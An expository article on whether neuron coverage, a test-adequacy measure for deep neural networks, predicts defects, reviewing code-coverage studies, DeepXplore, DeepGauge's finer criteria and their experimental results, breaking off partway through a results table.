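# Neuron Coverage as a Test-Adequacy Measure for Deep Neural Networks, and Whether It Predicts Defects

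## Code coverage before neural networks: what it measures and what it predicts

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a deep neural network, as the share of its neurons that at least one input activates. Researchers proposed it in 2017 by analogy with code coverage, which programmers have used since the 1960s to judge tests of ordinary software. People make three claims for coverage measures. The weakest is that coverage describes a set of tests by showing which parts of the system they reach. The second is that it helps people produce better tests by showing which parts the existing ones miss. The strongest is that high coverage shows testing to be sufficient. For ordinary programs, the evidence on this last claim was already mixed before anyone applied the idea to neural networks.

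### When to stop testing

A sizeable program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers run a selection of them, called a test suite. Tests can reveal bugs, but passing any number of them doesn't prove that no bugs remain, so no stopping point is strictly safe. Zhu, Hall and May observe in their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, that in practice many testers stop when they run out of time or money.

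Zhu and colleagues define a test-adequacy criterion in two forms. As a stopping rule, it is a function that takes a program *p*, a specification *s* and a test suite *t*, and returns true if the suite is enough and false if it is not. As a measurement, it takes the same three inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1. Choosing a threshold *r* turns a measurement *M* into a stopping rule: the suite is adequate when *M*(*p*, *s*, *t*) ≥ *r*. The measurement gives no reason to choose one *r* over another, so separate evidence is needed that suites that meet the threshold catch enough faults.

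In the mid-1970s Goodenough and Gerhart sought test-adequacy criteria that would guarantee that a program passing an adequate suite has no errors left. They required that all adequate suites for a program give the same pass-or-fail result, and that for every error at least one adequate suite be able to reveal it. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets both requirements, and they turned to workable approximations. Zhu and colleagues admit that two decades later it was still unclear how any of these approximations relates to the correctness of software that passes.

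### Three measures on one small program

Structural coverage is the most familiar family of approximations. It counts how many of a program's internal parts the tests exercise, and its members differ in what they take as a part. Suppose a bus company charges 10 for a ticket, and 5 for anyone who is under 18 or a student. A programmer writes this:

```python
def fare(age, student):
    price = 10
    if age < 18 and student:
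        price = 5
    return price
```

The third line contains a fault, since the rule calls for `or` and not `and`. Four passengers exhaust the combinations of the two conditions:

| Passenger | Under 18 | Student | Correct fare | Fare the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolgirl, 12 | yes | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Child, 4 | yes | no | 5 | 10 |
| Undergraduate, 20 | no | yes | 5 | 10 |
| Driver, 40 | no | no | 10 | 10 |

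*Statement coverage* is the share of statements that the suite runs. The schoolgirl test case alone runs every line, so coverage is 100 percent, but the program returns 5 and the test passes with the fault in place. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) uses the same confusion of "and" with "or" to show why testers regard statement coverage as a bare minimum.

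*Branch coverage*, also called decision coverage, requires each decision to come out both true and false. Adding the driver to the suite achieves that, but his fare is also correct, so the suite has full branch coverage and still misses the fault.

*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. The schoolgirl and the undergraduate differ only in whether they are under 18, so comparing them shows that age matters. Comparing the schoolgirl with the child shows that student status matters. Each comparison includes a passenger whom the program overcharges, so the tests reveal the fault.

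A decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2<sup>*n*</sup> to test every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logic in five airborne systems that found a few decisions with 36 or more conditions. With 36 independent inputs, testing every combination would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests. American aviation guidance has therefore required MC/DC for the most critical flight software.

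Even MC/DC cannot reveal missing code, because it is measured only on the code that exists. If passengers over 65 should also pay 5 but the programmer forgot them, no line, branch or condition would deal with age 65, so no structural measure would show the omission. For this reason, Hayhurst and colleagues want testers to derive their tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code that those tests did not execute. Coverage also does not depend on whether the tests pass. A tester who ran the program for the child and the undergraduate without checking the fares would get the same coverage figure as one who found the fault.

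### Do suites with more coverage find more faults?

The fare program shows that a stronger criterion can catch a fault that a weaker one misses, but not how often this happens in real software. To find out, researchers collect many test suites for the same program, measure the coverage of each, plant faults in the program and see which suites find them.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) reported the largest study of this design up to then. They used five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with between 628 and 7,947 developer-written test methods. For each program, they drew 1,000 random suites at each size, starting with 3, 10, and 30 test methods and going up to 3,000 where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites.

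Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants as faults. A mutant is a copy of a program in which a tool has made one small change, such as reversing a condition or removing a method call. A test suite "kills" a mutant when at least one of its tests fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed this of every mutant that survived the developers' whole suite, and excluded it. In one program, this removed 35 percent of the mutants. Some of those were presumably real faults that the developers' tests missed, a risk the paper acknowledges.

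They scored each suite in two ways. The raw score is the share of all remaining mutants that the suite kills. A test cannot kill a mutant in a line it never runs, so this score favours suites that run more code. The normalised score is therefore the share killed among the mutants the suite reaches, and it reflects how well the tests check the code they run.

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, from 1 (they always rise together) through 0 (no such tendency) to −1 (one always falls as the other rises). Pearson's version measures how near the points lie to a straight line, while Kendall's τ, which Inozemtseva and Holmes used, compares only rank order. It is the share of pairs of test suites that the two quantities rank the same way, minus the share that they rank in opposite ways.

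When suites of all sizes were analysed together, coverage looked like an excellent predictor. The τ between coverage and the raw score was between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five programs. With the normalised score, τ was between 0.50 and 0.84 in four programs and −0.35 in the fifth, a database system called HSQLDB, where high-coverage suites ran a lot of code without checking much of it.

But suite size alone could explain much of this. A suite of a thousand tests runs more code than a suite of three and makes more programs fail, and it would do both even if, among suites of equal size, coverage had no effect on which faults were found. A third quantity that drives two others in this way is called a confounder.

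Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared suites only with others of the same size, and the correlation always dropped, by an amount that depended on the program. In Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, τ between coverage and the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.94 means that the suite with more coverage was more effective in 97% of pairs, and a τ of 0.46 means that it was more effective in 73%. In Joda Time, a date and time library, τ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, so picking the suite with more coverage was no better than choosing at random. In general, coverage kept a moderate correlation with the raw score and a low one with the normalised score.

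Stronger criteria did not change the result. Besides statement and branch coverage, the study measured modified condition coverage, which is stricter than MC/DC because it requires every combination of conditions. The three measures ranked the full set of suites almost identically, with τ between 0.91 and 0.92 for each pair of measures. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning that some code has had too little testing, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. They advised against using a coverage figure as a target.

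### The dispute over suite size

At the same conference in 2014, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They compared about 250 Java projects, rather than many suites within one project, and found that statement coverage correlated strongly with mutant kills. Adding suite size to their model did not improve its predictions.

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen et al., 2020), Gopinath, Holmes and six others examine why such studies disagree. They reject both the view that size is a confounder and the practice of drawing random suites of a fixed size. They point out that developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, not to reach a set number such as 30, so the size of a suite follows from those goals. It is also unclear what counts as one test, since a programmer can merge ten into a single method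 without changing what they check.

Their statistical objection is that test-suite size and coverage are so closely tied that there is no good answer to which of them explains fault detection. Holding one fixed must weaken the apparent effect of the other, and that drop doesn't show what causes what. Size may drive both coverage and fault detection. It is also possible that developers who aim for coverage write more tests as a result, and so find more faults. In that case, size is part of how coverage works, and controlling for it removes some of the effect under study.

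Pearson's coefficient also has a ceiling when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a suite finds a particular fault. Its value for a normally distributed predictor cannot exceed about 0.8, and if nine suites in ten find the fault it cannot exceed 0.58, so even a perfect predictor would have only a moderate correlation. Chen and colleagues show this on a real fault that only 23 of 6,068 available tests reveal. A random tenth of the tests still finds it 91 percent of the time.

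The objection that random suites are unrealistic applies to the 2014 result, and so does the warning about causes. The ceiling does not seem to count against it, because Inozemtseva and Holmes scored suites by the share of thousands of mutants killed and used rank order. Still, the Joda Time suites of equal size did differ in coverage, though perhaps not by much, and the difference did not help to rank them by mutants killed.

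Chen and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 231 real faults that developers had fixed in Java programs. For each fault, they built suites from the developers' tests by picking tests at random and keeping only those that covered something new. They compared these with purely random suites of the same size, repeating the process a hundred times per fault. On average, the suites chosen for coverage detected the fault more often than the random ones. They also did at least as well as equally large suites chosen for killing mutants, until there was nothing left to cover.

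Then they worked in reverse, cutting suites that detected a fault down to smaller ones that still had full coverage. Many of the smaller suites no longer found the fault. When they instead cut suites down to smaller ones that killed the same mutants, most still found it. So for ordinary programs, coverage is a better guide than chance when choosing tests. Full coverage is weak evidence that the chosen tests are enough, and the two camps are closer on both points than their papers' titles suggest.

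### What a neural network changes

A neural network also runs as code, but a reader can learn very little from the code about what the network does. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed non-linear rule. One common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. Under this rule, a neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.5 that receives the inputs 1.0 and 0.6 gets a sum of 0.5 and outputs 0.5. If it receives 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is −0.29 and the output is 0.

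Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. An image classifier takes pixels as input and outputs a score for each possible label. Networks vary widely in size, and those examined in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) range from 478 to 563,210 neurons.

A training program, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights. It adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a large set of examples. In their survey *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) count this as a basic difference from ordinary software because the decision logic comes from data.

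Code coverage barely distinguishes one input from another in a neural network. A typical image classifier runs the same lines of code in the same order on every picture, and only the numbers differ. One input can therefore bring statement coverage of the prediction code close to 100 percent, missing little besides the handling of malformed files. A hand-written cat detector would need many `if` statements, which a tester could count. In a network, the corresponding distinctions lie in the weights and show up as neurons that respond strongly to some inputs and not to others. Neuron coverage counts those responses instead of lines of code.

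### What counts as a defect in a network

Testing whether coverage predicts faults requires counting faults, which is much harder for networks than for the fare program. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the software, from a failure, which is a run that produces a wrong output. The fare program has one fault and fails for every small child and every adult student. If a network mislabels three hundred photographs, it is hard to tell whether it has one fault or three hundred. Studies of neuron coverage count different things, which partly explains why they disagree.

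The simplest way to measure defects in a network is to run it on ordinary labelled data and count the inputs it misclassifies. These are errors that could really happen. But the count measures failures rather than the faults that cause them, so forty misclassified pictures of the same lorry in fog count as forty, even though they may share one cause. Somebody also has to supply the correct labels, and the count doesn't cover situations missing from the data. Finally, nobody expects a trained network to be right every time, and there is usually no specification of which mistakes are acceptable.

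An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Attack programs can produce any number of them, and they rarely need new labels because the original picture's label normally still applies. Harel-Canada and colleagues equate defect detection with the success of such attacks. The success rate depends on the attack and how large a change it may make, as well as on the network. It excludes mistakes on unaltered inputs and may include pictures that no camera would take.

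Some researchers group misclassified inputs by similarity and count each group as one defect, so all the misclassified images of lorries in fog would count once. Such a group is closer to what programmers mean by a fault, but whether it corresponds to one remains a guess, since two inputs can look alike and be misclassified for different reasons. The number of groups also depends on the grouping method and its settings, and the method may discard a rare error as noise if it resembles no other.

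Mutation analysis can also be applied to neural networks. The researcher deliberately alters the network, for instance by changing some weights or retraining it on corrupted data, and checks whether the test suite can distinguish the altered copy from the original. The researcher then knows exactly which faults exist, but not whether they resemble the faults networks have in practice. For ordinary programs, Inozemtseva and Holmes could cite several earlier studies in which mutants were reasonably good substitutes for real faults, but those studies alone do not establish that the same is true of altered weights. Training also involves chance, so two runs of the same correct code can produce networks that disagree on some inputs, and a difference in output does not necessarily indicate a fault.

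Real bugs in the training code include using the wrong formula for the error that training is supposed to reduce, and scaling images differently in training and in use. These are faults in the full sense, because a programmer can fix them by correcting a line of code. However, they are laborious to collect and cover only part of what can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues define machine-learning bugs to include those in the data, the learning program or the software framework beneath it. Even if the code is correct, a network trained only on pictures taken in sunshine can fail in the rain.

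## 2017: neuron coverage is defined and used to generate tests

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage as an estimate of how much of a network's learned logic a test suite exercises. At the time, people usually tested a network on a random part of the data, held back from training. Pei and colleagues likened this to testing a program with low code coverage, because random data repeats common cases and misses most rare ones. They also built a program, DeepXplore, that alters existing inputs to activate more neurons and make similar networks disagree.

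### From statements to neurons

A statement in a program uses the results of earlier statements and passes its own result to later ones, and a neuron does the same with the outputs of the previous layer. But a program can skip a statement, whereas every neuron computes something on every input. Pei and colleagues argued that a neuron's influence on later neurons shrinks with its output and vanishes at zero, which makes a neuron that outputs zero like a statement that did not run.

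To show what low coverage can miss, they describe a network that classifies pictures as cars or faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to blue. A clown with a blue nose would make both respond strongly. If the network labelled the clown a car, testers would probably never find out, since few test sets contain such a picture.

The clown example is a good argument for testing rare inputs, but a test set can cover the same neurons without it. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a blue car activates the blue neuron, so two everyday photographs cover both neurons without testing the combination. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, which was the weakest measure in the bus-fare example.

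The count also means little unless individual neurons correspond to something in the network's logic. Pei and colleagues relied on earlier research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect one particular feature of the input on its own. To check this, they compared 100 pairs of images of the same digit with 100 pairs of different digits in LeNet-5, a small network with 268 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Pairs of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, compared with 45.9 for pairs of different digits.

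Activation therefore reflects what the picture shows, at least its class. Two random sets of 84 neurons out of 268 would share only about 26. But the same figures suggest that neuron coverage barely distinguishes between inputs of one class. A second picture of a seven activates only about ten neurons that the first does not, yet a network may label one correctly and the other incorrectly.

### The definition and its threshold

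A neuron counts as activated by an input if its output on that input is greater than a threshold *t*. For a test suite *T* and a network whose neurons form the set *N*, neuron coverage is

NCov(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

Here out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, and the vertical bars give the size of a set. If the only test is a picture of a red car and it activates five of a network's eight neurons, coverage is 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

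Pei and colleagues' printed formula has the symbol ∀, "for all", where this one has "for at least one". Read literally, their formula counts only the neurons that every input activates, so adding a test could lower coverage but never raise it. They clearly meant "for at least one", because their text defines a neuron as covered when a single input takes it over the threshold.

A single threshold is hard to apply across the whole network because layers' outputs differ in scale. Neurons in the middle layers can often output any number from zero upwards, while those in the last layer of a classifier output probabilities between 0 and 1. Pei and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, separately for every input. They subtracted the layer's lowest output from each output and divided the result by the difference between the layer's highest and lowest outputs.

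Take a layer of four neurons and a suite of two inputs, A and B:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs on A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Rescaled outputs on A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Raw outputs on B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Rescaled outputs on B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At *t* = 0, every neuron exceeds the threshold on at least one input, so coverage is 100 percent. At *t* = 0.25, neuron 4 is no longer covered, because its highest value only equals the threshold, and coverage is 75 percent. At *t* = 0.75, only neuron 3 is covered, and coverage is 25 percent. The misprinted formula would give 25 percent even at *t* = 0, because only neuron 3 is above zero on both inputs.

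Rescaling makes a neuron's status depend on the other neurons in its layer. If neuron 3 had output 2 on input A instead of 4, neuron 4 would rescale to 0.5 and count as activated at *t* = 0.25, although its own output would still be 1. Rescaling also hides how strongly a layer responds overall. Outputs of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01 rescale to the same values as 0, 2, 4 and 1. Unless all the outputs in a layer are equal, each input activates at least one neuron there at any threshold below 1, however weak the response. *DeepGauge* (2018), which introduced several finer criteria, objects that one rescaled value can mean different things on different inputs.

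The definition does not fix a value for *t*, and coverage can take almost any value depending on the choice. *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria* (2019) reports that, in a rerun of DeepXplore, average coverage fell from 95.1 percent to zero on handwritten digits and from 95.7 percent to zero on photographs as the threshold rose. Part of the drop is inevitable because no rescaled output can exceed 1. Pei and colleagues set *t* to 0 in their worked example and to 0.75 in their comparison with code coverage.

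Researchers also differ on what to count as one neuron. Most image classifiers contain convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the picture and produce one output for each position. *DeepTest* (2017), which applied neuron coverage to driving networks, averages these outputs and treats the filter as a single neuron. DeepXplore reports 52 neurons for LeNet-1, a small digit network, and 268 for the larger LeNet-5. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports 3,350 and 44,426 for networks with the same names, presumably because it counts every position. A coverage percentage is hard to interpret without both the threshold and the counting rule.

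### How DeepXplore searches for tests

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job, but no labelled data. It uses differential testing, an older technique in which testers give the same input to several programs with the same purpose and treat any disagreement as a sign of a bug. If one driving network steers left and two others steer right, at least one of the three is probably wrong.

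The search changes an input little by little until the networks disagree:

1. Start from an existing input *x*, the seed, to which all the networks assign the same class *c*.
2. Choose one network *F<sub>j</sub>* at random. The search will try to change its answer while the other networks keep theirs.
3. Choose a neuron *n* that none of the tests saved so far has activated. (The program chooses one in each network, but the formula below shows only one.)
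4. Work out how a small change to each part of *x* would affect the joint objective, which rewards both disagreement and the activation of *n*.
5. Correct these changes so that the result is still a realistic input, and apply them to *x* in a small step.
6. Repeat from step 3 until *F<sub>j</sub>* gives a different class from the others. Then save *x* as a test, record which neurons it activates and move on to the next seed.

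The search ends when the saved tests reach a coverage target that the user has set. The joint objective is

obj(*x*) = Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *F<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] − λ<sub>1</sub> · *F<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] + λ<sub>2</sub> · *f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*)

In this formula, *F<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *i* assigns to the original class, and *f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) is the output of the chosen neuron. The weight λ<sub>1</sub> sets how much the search prioritizes lowering the chosen network's probability for the original class over keeping the other networks' probabilities high. The weight λ<sub>2</sub> sets how much coverage counts relative to disagreement.

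Suppose three networks classify pictures as cars or faces, and they give a picture of a red car probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 of being a car. The search has chosen the third network and a neuron with output 0.1, with λ<sub>1</sub> = 1 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.5. The objective starts at 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 + 0.05 = 1.00. Some steps later, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30 and the neuron's output is 0.6, so the objective is 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.65. The third network now labels the picture a face while the other two still label it a car, so DeepXplore saves the picture.

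Step 4 is possible because a network, unlike most programs, responds smoothly to small changes in its input. The *gradient* of the objective is the list of its slopes, one per pixel. Gradient ascent raises the objective by changing the pixel values in the direction of the gradient. Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps them fixed and adjusts the input.

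Without the correction in step 5, the search could easily produce pictures that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues let the program change images in three ways. It could lighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with one small rectangle, or scatter tiny black patches over it to imitate dust on the lens. Under the lighting rule, all pixels change by the same amount, so the gradient determines only whether the next step makes the picture lighter or darker. For Android apps, the program could add entries to the manifest, the file that declares such things as the permissions an app needs. It could not remove any, because that might break the app.

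These rules keep the tests plausible and close to the seeds. Foretellix's reviewer objected in a blog post about the paper, *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), that DeepXplore could produce only small modifications of existing data. Someone testing a driving network would also want pictures of traffic on the other side of the road, or of people painted on a bus. Pei and colleagues agreed in a reply quoted in the post that their image constraints were too inflexible. They had chosen changes that a gradient could guide efficiently.

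DeepXplore's cross-check cannot find a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such mistakes rare among networks that different people have built and trained. The reviewer at Foretellix was less confident, because every developer might have forgotten the same unusual situation. The networks may also disagree when none of them is wrong, for example where a car could safely turn either way, so somebody still has to check the results.

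### The evidence from fifteen networks

Pei and colleagues tried DeepXplore on five datasets, with three networks for each. For every network, it found inputs on which that network disagreed with the others, thousands in all. Finding one took no more than a second on average on an ordinary laptop. One driving network steered left on a picture of a road but right, towards the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

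They then compared neuron coverage with code coverage by running ten random test inputs through each network. All 15 networks reached 100 percent coverage of the lines of Python code. Neuron coverage, with *t* = 0.75, stayed below 34 percent:

| Dataset | Task | Neurons in each network | Neuron coverage from ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 52; 148; 268 | 32.7%; 33.1%; 25.7% |
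| ImageNet | Recognise objects in photographs | 14,888; 16,168; 94,059 | 1.5%; 1.1%; 0.3% |
| Driving | Choose a steering angle | 1,560; 1,560; 844 | 2.5%; 3.1%; 3.9% |
| Contagio | Detect malicious PDF files | 402; 602; 802 | 19.8%; 17.3%; 17.3% |
| Drebin | Detect malicious Android apps | 402; 102; 212 | 16.8%; 10%; 28.6% |

The comparison confirms that code coverage is useless for distinguishing between sets of network tests. It is weaker support for neuron coverage, because many other quantities would also be far from complete after ten inputs. One example is the share of possible brightness values that each pixel has taken, which nobody expects to reveal faults.

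Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in the three digit-recognition networks. Pei and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the networks' logic remained untested. That may be right, but some neurons may contribute to recognizing digits without ever coming close to the strongest response in their layer, which is what coverage at *t* = 0.75 requires. An input that pushed such a neuron over the threshold might not look like a digit.

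Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to generate a number of inputs equal to 1 percent of each original test set. On average, these covered 34.4 percent more neurons than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2 percent more than the same number of adversarial examples. This is expected, since DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate uncovered neurons. More surprisingly, adversarial examples covered about as many neurons as random inputs did, even though they cause many errors. Pei and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples expose only a narrow range of errors. The result also means that a test suite can contain many failures without having unusual neuron coverage.

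Pei and colleagues also added the generated inputs, 100 at a time, to the training set of the three digit networks, with labels decided by a vote among the networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percent more than with the same number of random or adversarial inputs. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because the paper lists accuracies above 98 percent for the same three networks, which leaves less than two percentage points to gain. The result is also weak evidence about coverage, because DeepXplore chooses inputs on which networks disagree, and these could be useful for training whether or not they activate new neurons.

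### With and without the coverage term

To separate the two goals, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on digit images with the coverage term in the objective and then without it. The first run gave these results:

| | Without the coverage term | With the coverage term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 69.4% | 70.6% | +1.2 percentage points |
| Average pixel distance | 237.9 | 283.3 | +19% |
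| Differences found | 871 | 776 | −11% |

A "difference" is an input on which the networks disagree, and the pixel distance is the sum of how much each of its pixels differs from the seed. The search that also aimed for coverage found fewer differences, and it altered those images more.

Pei and colleagues did not regard the lower count as a drawback. In their view, the coverage term steers the search toward varied differences between the networks, and without it the search would collect many with the same root cause. Anyone can inflate the count by making tiny changes to an image on which the networks already disagree. They made a similar point in the 2019 version of *DeepXplore* in *Communications of the ACM*, where they also accepted that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors.

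They are right that the number of failures is a poor measure of the number of faults, but their explanation is about root causes, which the experiment did not count. Pixel distance is a weak substitute. If the program heavily darkens two pictures of a seven, both end up far from their seeds, yet the networks may disagree about them for the same reason. So the 776 differences may have had more causes than the 871, or fewer. The gain in coverage was also so small that the run is weak evidence of what a large gain would do. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal for generating tests.

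In the experiment that came closest to testing DeepXplore on a known fault, Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on the normal digit data and another on a copy in which they had relabelled 30 percent of the nines as ones. DeepXplore then generated images that the first network labelled nine and the second labelled one. By looking for the training images most similar to these, the researchers identified 95.6 percent of the mislabelled images. However, the method needed a network trained on clean data for comparison, and the experiment did not test whether neuron coverage contributed to the result.

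None of these experiments compared many test suites by their coverage and the faults they found, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done for ordinary programs. The paper therefore supports DeepXplore as a fast way to find inputs on which similar networks disagree, but does not show whether suites with higher neuron coverage reveal more defects.

It also gives a reason to doubt neuron coverage as a stopping rule, because DeepXplore reached 100 percent in less than eight seconds for each of the digit networks and in just over three minutes for the slowest of the 15. The reviewer at Foretellix pointed out that a driving network could have 100 percent coverage and still be full of bugs if its developers had never trained it on unprotected left turns. Pei and colleagues replied that they completely agreed, and that full neuron coverage "will not provide any guarantees about all possible bugs".

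## 2018 to 2019: finer criteria built on neuron activations

By 2018, researchers were criticizing neuron coverage as too easy to satisfy. They proposed finer criteria that measure how strongly each neuron responds, how neurons change together, or how much the network's response to a test differs from its responses to the training data.

### Twenty-five altered digits

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) trained ten networks on the MNIST digits, each with three to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 20 to 100 neurons. For each network they picked 25 random images from the test set, and these reached almost 100 percent neuron coverage every time. They concluded that a trivial test suite can have high neuron coverage without containing any adversarial examples.

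Sun and colleagues altered the 25 digit images to raise coverage. An MNIST image shows a light digit on a black background, so most of its pixels are zero. They replaced each zero with a random value between 0 and 0.1, which added faint noise to the background. In their introduction, they omit this step and say that a few inputs from the training data are enough.

The paper gives no coverage figure for unaltered images, so readers can't tell how much the noise contributed to coverage. It may have contributed a lot, because the pixels may have been counted as neurons. The paper's formula counts only hidden neurons, but the paper calls the pixels "input neurons", and the noise was added because some of them were inactive. If the 784 pixels did count, the noise activated all of them, and each network had only 162 to 388 other neurons.

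High neuron coverage is easy to reach at a threshold of zero, but not at every threshold. Sun and colleagues counted a neuron as activated if its output was above zero, without rescaling. With rescaled outputs and *t* = 0.75, even the full MNIST test set left many neurons in the DeepXplore networks uncovered.

A higher threshold creates a different problem, because coverage hardly changes when adversarial examples are added to a test set. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) added 5,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 test images for a digit-recognition network, and neuron coverage at *t* = 0.5 rose only from 42.7 to 45.5 percent. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 and got almost the same coverage with adversarial examples as without them. A measure that changes so little when thousands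 of adversarial images are added is of little use for telling test suites apart, although Pei and colleagues had argued that even small gains in coverage make tests much more varied.

### Dividing up each neuron's range

Ma and colleagues attributed part of this to the use of one threshold for all neurons. Some neurons' outputs vary widely, while others stay close to a small value and may never reach a threshold that suits the rest. Ma's team therefore compared each neuron's output with its own range of outputs on the training data, recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron *n* as low<sub>*n*</sub> and high<sub>*n*</sub>. They then defined five criteria.

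*k-multisection neuron coverage* (KMNC) divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the test suite reaches. With *S*<sub>*n*,*i*</sub> for the *i*-th section of neuron *n*'s range,

KMNC(*T*, *k*) = Σ<sub>*n*∈*N*</sub> |{*i* : out(*n*, *x*) ∈ *S*<sub>*n*,*i*</sub> for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / (*k* · |*N*|)

*Neuron boundary coverage* (NBC) and *strong neuron activation coverage* (SNAC) look outside the range. Let *Upper* be the set of neurons that at least one test pushes above high<sub>*n*</sub>, and *Lower* the set that at least one test pushes below low<sub>*n*</sub>. Then

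NBC(*T*) = (|*Upper*| + |*Lower*|) / (2 · |*N*|)

SNAC(*T*) = |*Upper*| / |*N*|

*Top-k neuron coverage* (TKNC) is the share of neurons that are among the *k* strongest in their layer on at least one test. If top<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*, *i*) is the set of the *k* strongest neurons in layer *i* on input *x*,

TKNC(*T*, *k*) = |⋃<sub>*x*∈*T*</sub> ⋃<sub>*i*</sub> top<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*, *i*)| / |*N*|

The number of *top-k neuron patterns* (TKNP) counts how many different line-ups of strongest neurons, taken across all *l* layers, the suite produces:

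TKNP(*T*, *k*) = |{(top<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*, 1), …, top<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*, *l*)) : *x* ∈ *T*}|

The four-neuron layer in the DeepXplore example had raw outputs of 0, 2, 4 and 1 on input A and 3, 0, 6 and 0 on input B. Suppose that every neuron's output ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data, and *k* is 4 for KMNC and 1 for the last two criteria.

| Criterion | What A and B cover | Value |
|---|---|---|
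| KMNC | Two sections each for neurons 1, 2 and 4, and one for neuron 3, whose output of 6 lies outside its range | 7/16 |
| NBC | The region above neuron 3's range | 1/8 |
| SNAC | The region above neuron 3's range | 1/4 |
| TKNC | Neuron 3, the strongest on both inputs | 1/4 |
| TKNP | One line-up, with neuron 3 as the strongest | 1 |

(An output can fall exactly on the border between two sections. Ma and colleagues do not specify which section it then belongs to. The table assigns it to the upper one, and the other choice would give 6/16.)

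At *t* = 0, the same two inputs reach 100 percent neuron coverage, so the new criteria leave much more room for improvement. But NBC can never exceed one half in this layer, because the activation function turns negative sums into zero, so no output can fall below the training minimum. Full KMNC takes at least *k* tests, since each input reaches at most one of a neuron's *k* sections. The number of patterns has no fixed target and can be nearly the same as the number of tests. On ImageNet, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns in each of two large networks, even when a pattern recorded only the most active neuron in each layer.

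These scores depend on settings, just as neuron coverage depends on *t*. On LeNet-4, a digit network with 148 neurons, the MNIST test set had a KMNC of 70.4 percent with 1,000 sections and 39.7 percent with 10,000. Widening each neuron's range by one standard deviation at each end cut NBC from 9.1 to 0.3 percent.

### Why adversarial examples raise the scores

To evaluate the criteria, Ma and colleagues took the 10,000 MNIST test images and made an adversarial version of each with four well-known attack programs, FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW. They then measured coverage for the test images alone and for the test images together with each adversarial set. The results for LeNet-4 were:

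| | Test images alone | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, *k* = 10,000 | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
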